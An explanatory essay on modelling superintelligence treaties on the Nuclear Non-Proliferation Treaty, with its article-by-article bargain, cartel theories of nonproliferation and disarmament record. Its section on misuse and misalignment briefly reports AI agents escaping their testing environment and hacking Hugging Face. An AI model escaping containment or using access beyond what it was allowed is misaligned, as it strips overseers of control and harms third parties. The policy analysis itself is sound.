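# Treaties on superintelligence modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the problem of vertical proliferation

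## What is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and why is it a model for superintelligence?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a 1968 agreement in which most of the world's states promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, while five states that already had them kept them. It came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Since 2023, a number of politicians, AI executives and researchers have looked to the treaty and the inspectorate that serves it for a way to govern superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. No such AI exists yet, though some of the people trying to build it expect it within a few years.

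The treaty did much more to stop new states from getting nuclear weapons than to stop the five recognised nuclear powers from improving theirs. A superintelligence treaty on the same pattern could be just as lopsided, keeping most countries from developing superintelligence while a few leaders, today the United States and China, continued.

### The bargain, article by article

The treaty is short, with a preamble and eleven articles. The full text is in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA).

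The rest of the treaty depends on Article IX, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet that definition. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has nuclear weapons. The cut-off date had passed eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so no other country could become a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, even by rushing to test a device.

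Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Article II bars the other parties from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring such weapons, and from seeking help in making them. Both articles also cover "other nuclear explosive devices", so a state cannot avoid the ban by claiming that a bomb is for a peaceful purpose such as digging canals.

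The treaty's verification rules are in Article III, which requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the agency uses to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. They cover all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. Exporters, including the five nuclear-weapon states, may supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if safeguards will apply. The article does not require the five to open their own programmes to inspectors.

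The treaty's original safeguards were weaker than they sound. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads nuclear weapons work at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, explained in the magazine Asterisk that under a basic agreement the state itself declares which materials and facilities inspectors will see. In the 1990s the IAEA found that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. It responded with an Additional Protocol giving inspectors wider access, but this applies only in the about 140 states that have volunteered for it.

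In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the parties promise each other the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. These terms are a real benefit, but they also leave a loophole, because a state may enrich uranium for reactor fuel under inspection and come very close to a weapon without breaking any rule.

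Article VI is the other half of what the non-nuclear-weapon states get in return. It commits each party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The duty is to negotiate, with no deadline, warhead limit or inspections, and it applies to all parties, not only the five nuclear-weapon states. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the wording between themselves, and it fell far short of what most non-nuclear-weapon states had wanted as a counterweight to Article II. Those states cannot tighten it by outvoting the five, because Article VIII gives every nuclear-weapon state a veto over amendments.

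Finally, Article X lets any party leave if that party itself decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, with its reasons. The same article required the parties to decide, after twenty-five years, how long to extend the treaty, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. They hold a review conference every five years or so, and the one in 2026 ended without an agreed document, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) noted.

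### Horizontal and vertical proliferation

Specialists distinguish two kinds of proliferation. Horizontal proliferation is the spread of a capability to states or groups that did not have it, as when Pakistan built its first bomb. Vertical proliferation is the growth or improvement of a capability among those that already have it, as when the United States builds a more accurate warhead.

The NPT treats horizontal and vertical proliferation very differently. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to supply nuclear weapons, Article II forbids other states to acquire them, and Article III provides for inspections. Vertical proliferation is addressed only by Article VI and by an aspiration in the preamble to end the arms race at the earliest possible date. A nuclear-weapon state can multiply its warheads, redesign them and put them on better missiles without breaching Articles I to III. It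 can even take advice from another nuclear-weapon state, because Article I's ban on assistance covers only assistance to non-nuclear-weapon states. The NPT therefore contains no vertical limit, meaning a rule that restricts the leading states' own programmes. What the five nuclear-weapon states have done under Article VI is disputed, but *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) found that every nuclear-armed state was still modernising its arsenal in 2025.

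### How far the bomb spread

When negotiations on the treaty began, there was good reason to expect nuclear weapons to spread to many more countries. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters that he was "haunted by the feeling" that the world's four nuclear powers might become ten by 1970 and "15 or 20" by 1975. He had a reason to sound alarmed, since he was defending his efforts to get a ban on nuclear tests, but he had not made the numbers up. As Robichaud recounted in Asterisk, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a secret study a month earlier that named eight states that might have the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel.

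Half of the countries on that list did get nuclear weapons, though not all by McNamara's date, and one of the four, South Africa, dismantled its six warheads in 1989. Kristensen and Korda list nine nuclear-armed states today: the five in the NPT's upper tier plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Nine is a good result compared with Kennedy's forecast. It is harder to establish how much of the credit belongs to the treaty, because American and Soviet security guarantees, export controls and the threat of sanctions also discouraged proliferation. Robichaud thinks the NPT in its early years was "more signal than barrier". France and China stayed out at first, as did several states with active weapons programmes.

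Of the four states that got nuclear weapons later, Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT. Israel secretly built its bomb in 1967. In 1974 India tested what it called a "peaceful" nuclear explosive, which Article II forbids for parties to the treaty. Pakistan got its bomb only after India's test. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, a former prime minister, had once said Pakistanis would eat grass or leaves to have one. None of the three broke the NPT, because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and anyone copying the design has to take that into account.

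North Korea signed the treaty and later left it. According to the chronology in *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), it began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras on 22 December 2002, and ordered the inspectors out five days later. The IAEA's board passed a resolution on 6 January calling for urgent cooperation, and on 10 January the Security Council received North Korea's notice of withdrawal. North Korea did not wait out the three-month notice period. It had given notice in 1993 and then suspended it, and it now argued that most of the period had already passed. It tested a bomb in 2006. Arms-control specialists call this "breakout", which means that a party leaves or breaks an agreement and goes straight for the forbidden capability.

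North Korea is the only state to have used Article X, according to Profile's *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*, a Russian news report of November 2026. Iran may be next. After American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, 130 members of its parliament called for withdrawal. Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* summarises their statement, which complained of the treaty's "structural discrimination", among other things. In November Iran's foreign ministry still described the country as a member.

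### From the bomb to superintelligence

The nuclear comparison took hold within months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in late 2022. In a memo published in May 2023, the company's founders predicted that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts" (quoted by Robichaud in Asterisk). Around the same time, prominent AI researchers signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), a critique of the whole analogy, notes that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also proposed an AI counterpart to the IAEA.

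The idea has since moved closer to governments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the call for "something like the IAEA" at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Only a couple of years away from true superintelligence’*. In September, twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Union signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The signatories did not name the IAEA, but the institution they described clearly resembles it. None of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states signed. The same month, *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to show the statesmanship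 of the Cold War non-proliferation treaties.

Most of these people invoke the IAEA, but few describe an equivalent of the NPT. The IAEA is older than the treaty and can inspect only what states have agreed to let it inspect. The NPT determined which states had to accept inspections and which did not. A call for an "IAEA for AI" leaves open who would have to accept inspections, which is the question on which the United States and China have the most to lose.

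The comparison has a physical basis, because nuclear weapons and leading AI models both depend on inputs that are hard to obtain. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few facilities can make. A leading AI model needs a great deal of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it), and therefore thousands of specialised chips. Klyman and Piliero accept this part of the parallel and estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power. They reject most of the rest because, they argue, no line separates civilian from military AI and nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, prefers to compare AI risk to a pathogen.

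The word "superintelligence" is used in more than one sense. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that Altman has described a system that would run a major company better than any executive and do better research than any scientist, which is close to the definition above. Washington now uses the term far more loosely. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments is therefore about AI in general.

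People who want international control of superintelligence are worried about two different harms, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that somebody does with an AI system, such as a terrorist using a drug-discovery model to help make a neurotoxin. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, and if the system is highly capable, humans could lose control. Small cases of misalignment have already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* listed this episode, which involved no human misuser, among the reasons for the leaders' statement.

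A warhead can go off by accident, but it has no aims, so the NPT's drafters could treat nuclear danger largely as a matter of who held the weapons. That reasoning applies reasonably well to the misuse of superintelligence, at least for anyone who trusts the holders. It applies badly to misalignment, because if a system escapes its developers' control, it matters little whether they worked for a responsible government. Robichaud pointed out in 2023 that separating peaceful uses from military ones, which is the IAEA's main job, does not help much against a powerful civilian system that is misaligned. Rules against horizontal proliferation might therefore satisfy someone who fears only misuse, but anyone who fears misalignment also needs a limit on vertical proliferation.

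### A universal ban or a cartel

A universal ban would forbid superintelligence to every party, including the leading states. In NPT terms, everybody would live under Article II, and Article IX would disappear. Inspectors would visit American and Chinese data centres on the same terms as Brazilian ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted a treaty of this kind. The ban would appeal to states well behind the frontier, since they would be giving up something they were unlikely to get first. The burden would fall on the leading states, which would have to abandon a race that each hopes to win and rely on the inspectors to catch any rival that kept going.

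A cartel is a group of states that cooperate to keep a capability for themselves and deny it to others. Its members would refuse to pass advanced chips or their strongest models to outsiders, much as in Article I, and would press outsiders to renounce superintelligence. In exchange, they might offer access to useful AI services, roughly as in Article IV. They would continue their own development, perhaps with a promise like the one in Article VI. The leaders would find such an agreement far easier to sign, but they have not signed one yet. According to The Tribune, the September summit produced only talks and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither commits the two governments to deny AI to anyone else.

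A cartel could in principle bind its own members too. Webindia123's *I love people more* (2026) reported that Altman has proposed something similar for AI developers, though not for states. His plan would set evolving limits on how far AI systems may surpass humans, and each further advance would depend on stronger safety measures. If governments wrote such a rule into a treaty, it would be a vertical limit, and the NPT has no equivalent.

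Timing is a problem for both designs, because the five nuclear-weapon states had the bomb before they signed the NPT, whereas no state yet has superintelligence. The NPT's most powerful members could therefore join without forgoing the bomb. The treaty recognised the weapons they had and committed them to negotiate disarmament.

Because superintelligence does not exist yet, a universal ban would involve no arsenals to dismantle or hidden stockpiles to find, and stopping short of a weapon is surely easier than surrendering one. But the leaders would have to give up something they think is near. In February, Altman estimated that early versions might be "a couple of years" away. Nuclear history offers little guidance, because nobody tried to negotiate before the first bomb existed. The United States proposed international oversight of atomic energy soon after the Second World War, while it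 was still the only country with the bomb, but the proposal failed. Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, was certain in retrospect that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American ones.

A cartel of states allowed to build superintelligence would be harder to define than the NPT's group of nuclear-weapon states. Article IX of the NPT identified those states by an undisputed fact, a nuclear explosion before a certain date. There is no such fact about superintelligence, so the cartel's founders would have to choose members by a proxy, such as how much training compute a country commands, and would be licensing them to build something that does not exist. Governments that joined the NPT in 1968 knew roughly what weapons the five nuclear states had and what those weapons could do, whereas a government that accepted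 the lower tier of an AI treaty today would be granting others an advantage whose size nobody can estimate. If the worry about misalignment is right, it would also be accepting a share of the danger.

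## Why did most states accept a treaty that let five keep the bomb?

Most governments accepted the NPT's unequal terms, many of them quickly. Membership rose from 46 states to 91 by 1975, according to Robichaud's article in Asterisk. Scholars usually explain this by describing the treaty as either a grand bargain, in which states without the bomb received benefits in return for their restraint, or a cartel, in which the superpowers kept the weapon for themselves and made everyone else go along.

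### A bargain or a cartel?

Diplomats tend to describe the treaty as a bargain. At its review conference in 2000, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, described a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for a commitment by the states that had them to give them up eventually, as the Carnegie Endowment (2000), a Washington think tank, reported. The states that made this promise were also offered access to civilian nuclear technology. According to a later Carnegie Endowment article (2010), the rules had to satisfy the core interests of the states without nuclear weapons because nobody could force those states to renounce the weapons for good.

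If the treaty is a bargain, most states should join willingly, and their support should weaken when the nuclear powers fail to keep their side. Some states, such as Mexico, Peru and Senegal, did join willingly and ratified quickly. But a bargain gives each state a reason to want the others to comply, even if it plans to cheat. A government with a frightening neighbour could accept help with reactors, benefit from other countries' restraint and build a bomb anyway. Promises alone would not stop it, and a promise to negotiate on disarmament was little to offer in return for giving up the bomb permanently.

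On the cartel view, states comply where the superpowers have leverage over them and cheat where they can get away with it. That explains the treaty's two tiers and why Washington and Moscow settled so much of the text between themselves. But it implies that scores of governments wanted the bomb and gave in to pressure, when most never tried to build one, and that two Cold War rivals had the means to police them all. It also doesn't explain the rivals' own behaviour, since each could have strengthened its side by helping its allies get the bomb.

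### Coe and Vaynman's model

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think each explanation is partly right. Their 2015 paper, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combines the two in a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of how players choose when each one's best move depends on what the others do.

The players are the two superpowers and the remaining states. Each remaining state decides whether to seek the bomb. Most prefer a world where no new state has it to one where many do, but a few want it regardless of the consequences. The superpowers decide whether to coerce the states that try, which also hurts the superpowers, because a government that imposes sanctions loses trade and goodwill.

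Most states' restraint depends on the restraint of others. A state that forgoes the bomb while its neighbour builds one is worse off than if both had gone without, so it needs some assurance that somebody will stop the neighbour. The historian Hal Brands stressed this point in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017), a collection of scholars' reviews. On this argument, states accept restraint largely because they expect the great powers to keep other states seeking the bomb from getting ahead of them.

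How hard that is for the superpowers depends on how many states they have to coerce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 states could build a bomb and the superpowers are willing to coerce at most 20 of them. If all 100 want the bomb, 80 will go ahead. If 90 hold back willingly, the superpowers need to coerce only ten, half as many as they are willing to. So the superpowers can stop every state that still wants a bomb only if most states comply willingly, which they do only when they expect the superpowers to deal with the rest.

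The superpowers also have to worry about each other. If Washington restrains its allies while Moscow helps a friendly state get the bomb, Washington weakens its own side. Each therefore needs the other to share the burden and to refuse help to its own clients. Coe and Vaynman call this arrangement "collusion" because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and made it to the disadvantage of other countries. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since applied the idea of a cartel to AI in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

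According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s, but until well into the 1960s each saw advantages in letting selected clients have nuclear weapons. Then France and China acquired them, and France made trouble inside NATO while China quarrelled with Moscow. Both superpowers learned that nuclear allies were harder to manage, and they became more willing to enforce a treaty.

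Coe and Vaynman use diplomatic history to show that the two governments pressed other states to accept the treaty, responded to suspicious nuclear activity, and withheld assistance and reassurance from states that wanted the bomb. They also assembled a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, which supported the model's predictions. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found. This is good evidence that the superpowers colluded but weaker evidence about why they started, and historians have criticized it on that point.

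### The case for strategic parity

Leopoldo Nuti, a historian at Roma Tre University, accepts that the superpowers colluded but thinks Coe and Vaynman are wrong about the cause. In his review for *Article Review Forum 68*, Nuti argued that American policy changed because the Soviet Union became able to strike the United States. Before then, the United States could share nuclear weapons with NATO allies at little risk to itself, and the Eisenhower administration began to do so in the late 1950s. By 1960 a congressional committee was alarmed by how little control the United States had over some of these weapons in Europe.

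Once Soviet weapons could reach American cities, a war that began with one of those shared weapons could have destroyed the United States. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made both governments more aware of the danger. The United States wanted tighter control of its arsenal. The Soviet Union worried most about a nuclear-armed West Germany, and Nuti thinks this mattered far more to Soviet leaders than their quarrel with China. In his account, the two powers were trying to stabilise Europe, and non-proliferation was partly a by-product.

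Soviet conduct towards India fits Nuti's version well. In the late 1960s a Soviet diplomat at the UN said that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test. West Germany had already signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India might help to balance China. The Americans made exceptions too. Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of Pakistan's nuclear programme that Washington still objected but would "set that aside for the time being". These exceptions suggest that non-proliferation was not the superpowers' first priority.

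One can accept Nuti's history and keep most of the model. Coe and Vaynman's point about the practicality of coercion holds whatever first brought the superpowers together. Nuti's objection concerns whether rivals can reach such an understanding before each has reason to fear the other. Julia Macdonald, a political scientist in the same forum, also objected that the model has exactly two superpowers, and asked whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had.

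### What each state's consent costs

Coe and Vaynman concentrate on who bears the burden of enforcement, while Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, examines what each state demands in return for its consent. He treats the nuclear powers as a single buyer, which he calls the cartel, and the other states as sellers of their right to build a bomb. In his model, states with dangerous rivals demand more for giving up that right.

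Verdier starts with two neighbours, each deciding whether to arm. Building the bomb costs *c*, and *z* is the intensity of their rivalry. If neither arms, both get 0. If both arm, neither gains an advantage and each loses *c*. If only one arms, it gets *z* − *c* and its neighbour gets −*z*. When *z* is larger than *c*, each does better by arming, whatever the other does. Both therefore arm, even though both would be better off if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

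The cartel moves first. It offers a reward *a* for joining the treaty and threatens a sanction *d* for staying out. The neighbours then accept or refuse, one after the other, and any that accept choose whether to comply or cheat. Cheating risks a further sanction, though inspectors may miss it. For a state to prefer joining and complying to staying out, the offer must satisfy

*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*

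In words, the reward and the avoided punishment must together be worth at least as much as the net gain from arming alone.

If *c* = 2, a state with a mild rivalry of *z* = 3 needs incentives worth 1, while a state with *z* = 10 needs incentives worth 8. A uniform treaty generous enough for the second state would give the first eight times what it needed. Separate deals avoid that waste, but negotiating one with every country takes a lot of diplomatic effort. Verdier shows that the cartel does best by offering everyone a modest treaty, adding private deals for states that need more, and leaving out states that would need too much.

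States that lose little by complying accept the treaty as it stands. Verdier puts Mexico, Ecuador and Morocco in this group, along with Sweden, which had a weapons programme. In 1963 Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that his country could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but had no desire to, and that the decision would depend on whether West Germany got them. Coe and Vaynman's model relies on this kind of conditional restraint.

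States with middling costs get extra inducements. Norway and other NATO members had American protection. When South Korea arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction there and promised to keep its troops in the country. After the Soviet Union broke up, American mediation and money helped bring Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan into the treaty without nuclear weapons.

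India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the treaty because they wanted more in return for joining than the United States and the Soviet Union would give. The two superpowers punished them for this, chiefly through trade. The treaty at first let outsiders buy nuclear goods under weaker inspections than members had to accept. The superpowers, which supplied nearly all the world's nuclear fuel until 1977, closed this loophole by demanding the same inspections from everyone.

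The country examples prove little alone, since it is easy to decide after India refused to join that compliance must have been too burdensome for it. Verdier therefore also tests the model on membership data, and reports a statistical relation between the burden of compliance, the incentives a country received and its decision to join. A larger weakness is that the model treats the nuclear powers as one player. Nuti disagrees with Coe and Vaynman about how the United States and the Soviet Union managed to act together despite their rivalry.

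### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Sanctions achieve little if a determined government can buy what it needs elsewhere. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that nuclear weapons spread faster when suppliers compete and more slowly when they form a cartel, meaning a group of exporters that agree on what not to sell. The members of such a cartel can include countries with no nuclear weapons.

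India used competition between supplier countries to get nuclear technology. Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear programme, visited Moscow in 1955 while the Americans were trying to arrange a reactor sale, and the Indians then let the Americans wonder what the Soviets had offered. They also told the British enough about their talks with France to get a better design. In this way India obtained a British reactor design, a Canadian reactor, American heavy water and help with a plant for extracting plutonium. The Canadian reactor and the American extraction technology were essential to the 1974 test.

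The United States and the Soviet Union responded the following year by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body of exporting countries that follow common rules on nuclear sales. Britain, Canada and Japan were also early members, as were France and West Germany, which joined only after pressure from both superpowers. Under guidelines adopted in January 1976, members were to refrain from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that lacked them. Enrichment plants can make bomb-grade uranium, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used fuel. Members could still sell reactors under safeguards, because a reactor alone does not give its owner usable bomb material. The group decides unanimously, so any member can block an exception.

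South Korea was one of the first countries affected by the change. It had begun to seek a nuclear option in 1969, when Richard Nixon started to reduce America's military presence abroad, and American analysts had thought it could have a bomb within ten years. Gheorghe describes how Washington persuaded France, in return for compensation, to withdraw its offer of a reprocessing plant, while Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. Seoul began to back down in January 1976. But South Korea also relied on American troops, and Verdier uses the same episode to illustrate a private deal. The case therefore does not show how well an export cartel would work against a country that didn't depend on a protector.

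The cartel also failed to stop some sensitive exports. In 1978 France sold Romania shielded chambers for handling radioactive fuel, with less intrusive inspections than an American competitor would have required, and Romania used them to extract a little plutonium in 1985. Pakistan, which never joined the group, supplied enrichment technology to North Korea and Iran. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, the United States pushed the group to tighten its rules. Members then agreed to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, and to require buyers to accept inspections at all their nuclear facilities.

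Gheorghe counts seven states that got the bomb between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, when South Africa's disarmament offset North Korea's arrival. The first figure makes the contrast look sharper than it was because it includes the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had all tested a bomb by the end of 1952, when the nuclear market was only beginning. Without them, the count is four new nuclear states in the 22 years before the suppliers organised and two in the 16 years after, which is only a slowdown. The negotiating records from India, South Korea and Romania are better evidence, because they show buyers exploiting competition among suppliers and then losing the chance to do so.

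In Gheorghe's theory, whether exporters can form a cartel depends on how many great powers there are and how intense their rivalry is. One dominant power can impose rules most easily. Two can do so if their rivalry is mild, and several hostile powers are the least likely to succeed. Gheorghe expects proliferation to increase as American dominance fades. By 2019 the suppliers already disagreed about membership, with China resisting India's admission and favouring Pakistan's.

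### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered a much more ambitious scheme than the treaty. The American representative at the UN, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control atomic energy everywhere and have the power to inspect. A history by Los Alamos National Laboratory describes this as the first formal American proposal for international control. The United States would have given up its own bombs, but only after the controls were working.

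The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan on the last day of 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it in the Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) attributes the refusal to Stalin's progress towards a bomb. He would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty that might preserve the American lead, even briefly. The Soviets proposed that the United States disarm before the authority began work, knowing that Washington would refuse. Truman and Baruch would not compromise, and a growing number of senior American officials wanted to keep the monopoly.

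Zaidi and Dafoe studied these negotiations in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) for lessons about governing AI and other new technologies. They concluded, among other things, that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. In 1946, though, broad support was not enough without the consent of both the United States and the Soviet Union.

The Baruch Plan was much closer to a universal ban than the NPT. It would have required the United States to give up its bombs and the Soviet Union to stop building one. Twenty-two years later, the NPT let both keep everything they had, which helps explain why they found it easier to accept.

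### Did agreement have to wait for mutual vulnerability?

Nuti's argument and the failure of 1946 suggest that rivals will cooperate to contain a weapon only when each can destroy the other with it. The dates give this some support. The superpowers failed to agree when only one of them had the bomb. They signed a partial ban on nuclear testing in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and the NPT in 1968. The Soviet Union still had far fewer warheads than the United States in 1968, so mutual vulnerability explains their cooperation better than equal arsenals would.

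The United States and the Soviet Union had already cooperated to set up the IAEA in 1957, before the Soviet Union had much ability to strike American territory. Elisabeth Roehrlich, another historian in the forum, asked how this fitted Coe and Vaynman's account. It is only a modest exception, because the early agency had little authority and the Soviet Union and its allies refused to let it inspect their facilities.

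The delay after the Cuban missile crisis is harder to explain. Ten months later, in August 1963, the United States signed an agreement with India related to India's first nuclear power stations. The superpowers had been vulnerable to each other for more than a decade when they organised an effective export cartel in 1975, and they did so only after an Indian nuclear explosion prompted them to.

The United States, Russia and China can still destroy one another, but their cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons has decayed. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) describes how Russia helped to negotiate the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and supported UN sanctions on North Korea. That support faltered after the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and largely collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. China has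 also become more protective of Iran and North Korea. Mutual vulnerability is therefore not enough to keep a cartel of nuclear powers together.

It may still be necessary, but one treaty is not enough to show whether it is. Fear of a German bomb, trouble with nuclear allies and Soviet missiles all pushed the superpowers in the same direction during the same decade. The terms also changed, from requiring nuclear powers to give up the bomb to letting them keep it.

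### What a cartel needs

Taken together, these theories suggest that a cartel of leading states can hold only if:

- each leader believes it would lose more from the spread of the capability, even to its own allies, than it would gain by sharing it;
- the leaders are few, and their rivalry is mild enough for each to trust the others not to arm their clients;
- most other states would accept restraint willingly so long as their neighbours are restrained too, which leaves only a few to coerce;
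- the leaders have rewards and protection to offer, and can vary the offer from state to state;
- they can detect cheating often enough, and punish it severely enough, to make it a bad gamble;
- the main suppliers of whatever the capability requires all belong to the cartel or obey its rules, and no capable outsider is willing to sell.

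## Did the nuclear states disarm, and has it mattered to the treaty?

The five nuclear-weapon states have not disarmed. The world has far fewer warheads than it did in the 1980s, but all five are modernising their arsenals and no treaty in force limits how many warheads any of them may have. Most of the other parties have still complied with the NPT.

### Fewer warheads, better weapons

By the usual estimates, the world had a little under 40,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT opened for signature in 1968, about three-quarters of them American. Article VI called for an early end to the arms race, but the total kept rising until 1986 because the Soviet Union built warheads much faster than the United States retired them. The regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates the peak at about 70,300. By the start of 2026, the total had fallen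 to about 12,187.

That is a fall of 83 per cent from the peak, and most of it came in the 1990s. In 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union broke up, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which cut their long-range weapons. Article VI had been in force for two decades by then, so the end of the Cold War explains the cuts better than the NPT does.

The falling warhead total also makes the nuclear states' record on disarmament look better than it is. The total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, and it still falls each year only because the United States and Russia are dismantling them. The number available to the world's armed forces is about 9,745, and Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reported that 2025 was the ninth year in a row in which it rose.

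A count of warheads also doesn't measure what the weapons can do. In August 1968, weeks after the NPT opened for signature, the United States flight-tested missiles that could each carry several warheads and send them to different targets. Four years later the superpowers agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers, but the agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, so both sides kept adding warheads without breaking it.

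Improvements of this kind continue. Kristensen and Korda describe American programmes to replace the country's land-based missiles, missile submarines and bombers, along with their warheads. In October 2025 Russia tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile that it said flew 14,000 kilometres. The new American land-based missile will cost about 81 per cent more than planned, and Russia's new heavy missile is more than eight years late. Both governments are persisting, largely because each wants to be sure it could still strike back after a surprise attack. When one improves its missiles or its defences, the other has a reason to respond.

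The smaller nuclear powers' arsenals are growing too. China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier, and it now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. In 2022 the Pentagon expected it to have about 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. France has about 290 warheads and plans two more squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft by 2035, which will require a larger stockpile. In early 2026 it announced that it would stop publishing the size of its stockpile. Britain had planned to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads, but in 2021 it raised its ceiling from 225 to 260.

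### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never properly resumed, and in 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty.

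Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits informally for a year after the treaty expired. Trump called this a "good idea", but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that the United States never formally answered. American officials objected that the treaty left out Russia's short-range weapons, and they wanted a new one that also covered China. China replied that it would not join disarmament talks "at this stage" and that the two largest nuclear powers should cut their arsenals first. Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

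Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the first meeting of its kind. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning Trump had told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building weapons, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 of his, which he called "a hard thing".

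### How the five defend their record

In *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, Yeaw (2026) told the other parties that the United States had eliminated thousands of weapons since the 1990s and stopped making nuclear material for bombs. He said American modernisation was mainly replacing ageing systems, and contrasted this with what Russia and China were doing. He also stressed that Article VI applies to all five nuclear-weapon states.

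China's representative answered that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to pass its own "special and primary responsibilities" on to others. (Russia's total arsenal is actually slightly larger.) The American reading fits the text of Article VI, but China's also has some merit because the American military stockpile is about six times the size of China's. In practice, a government can use either reading to justify waiting for others to act first.

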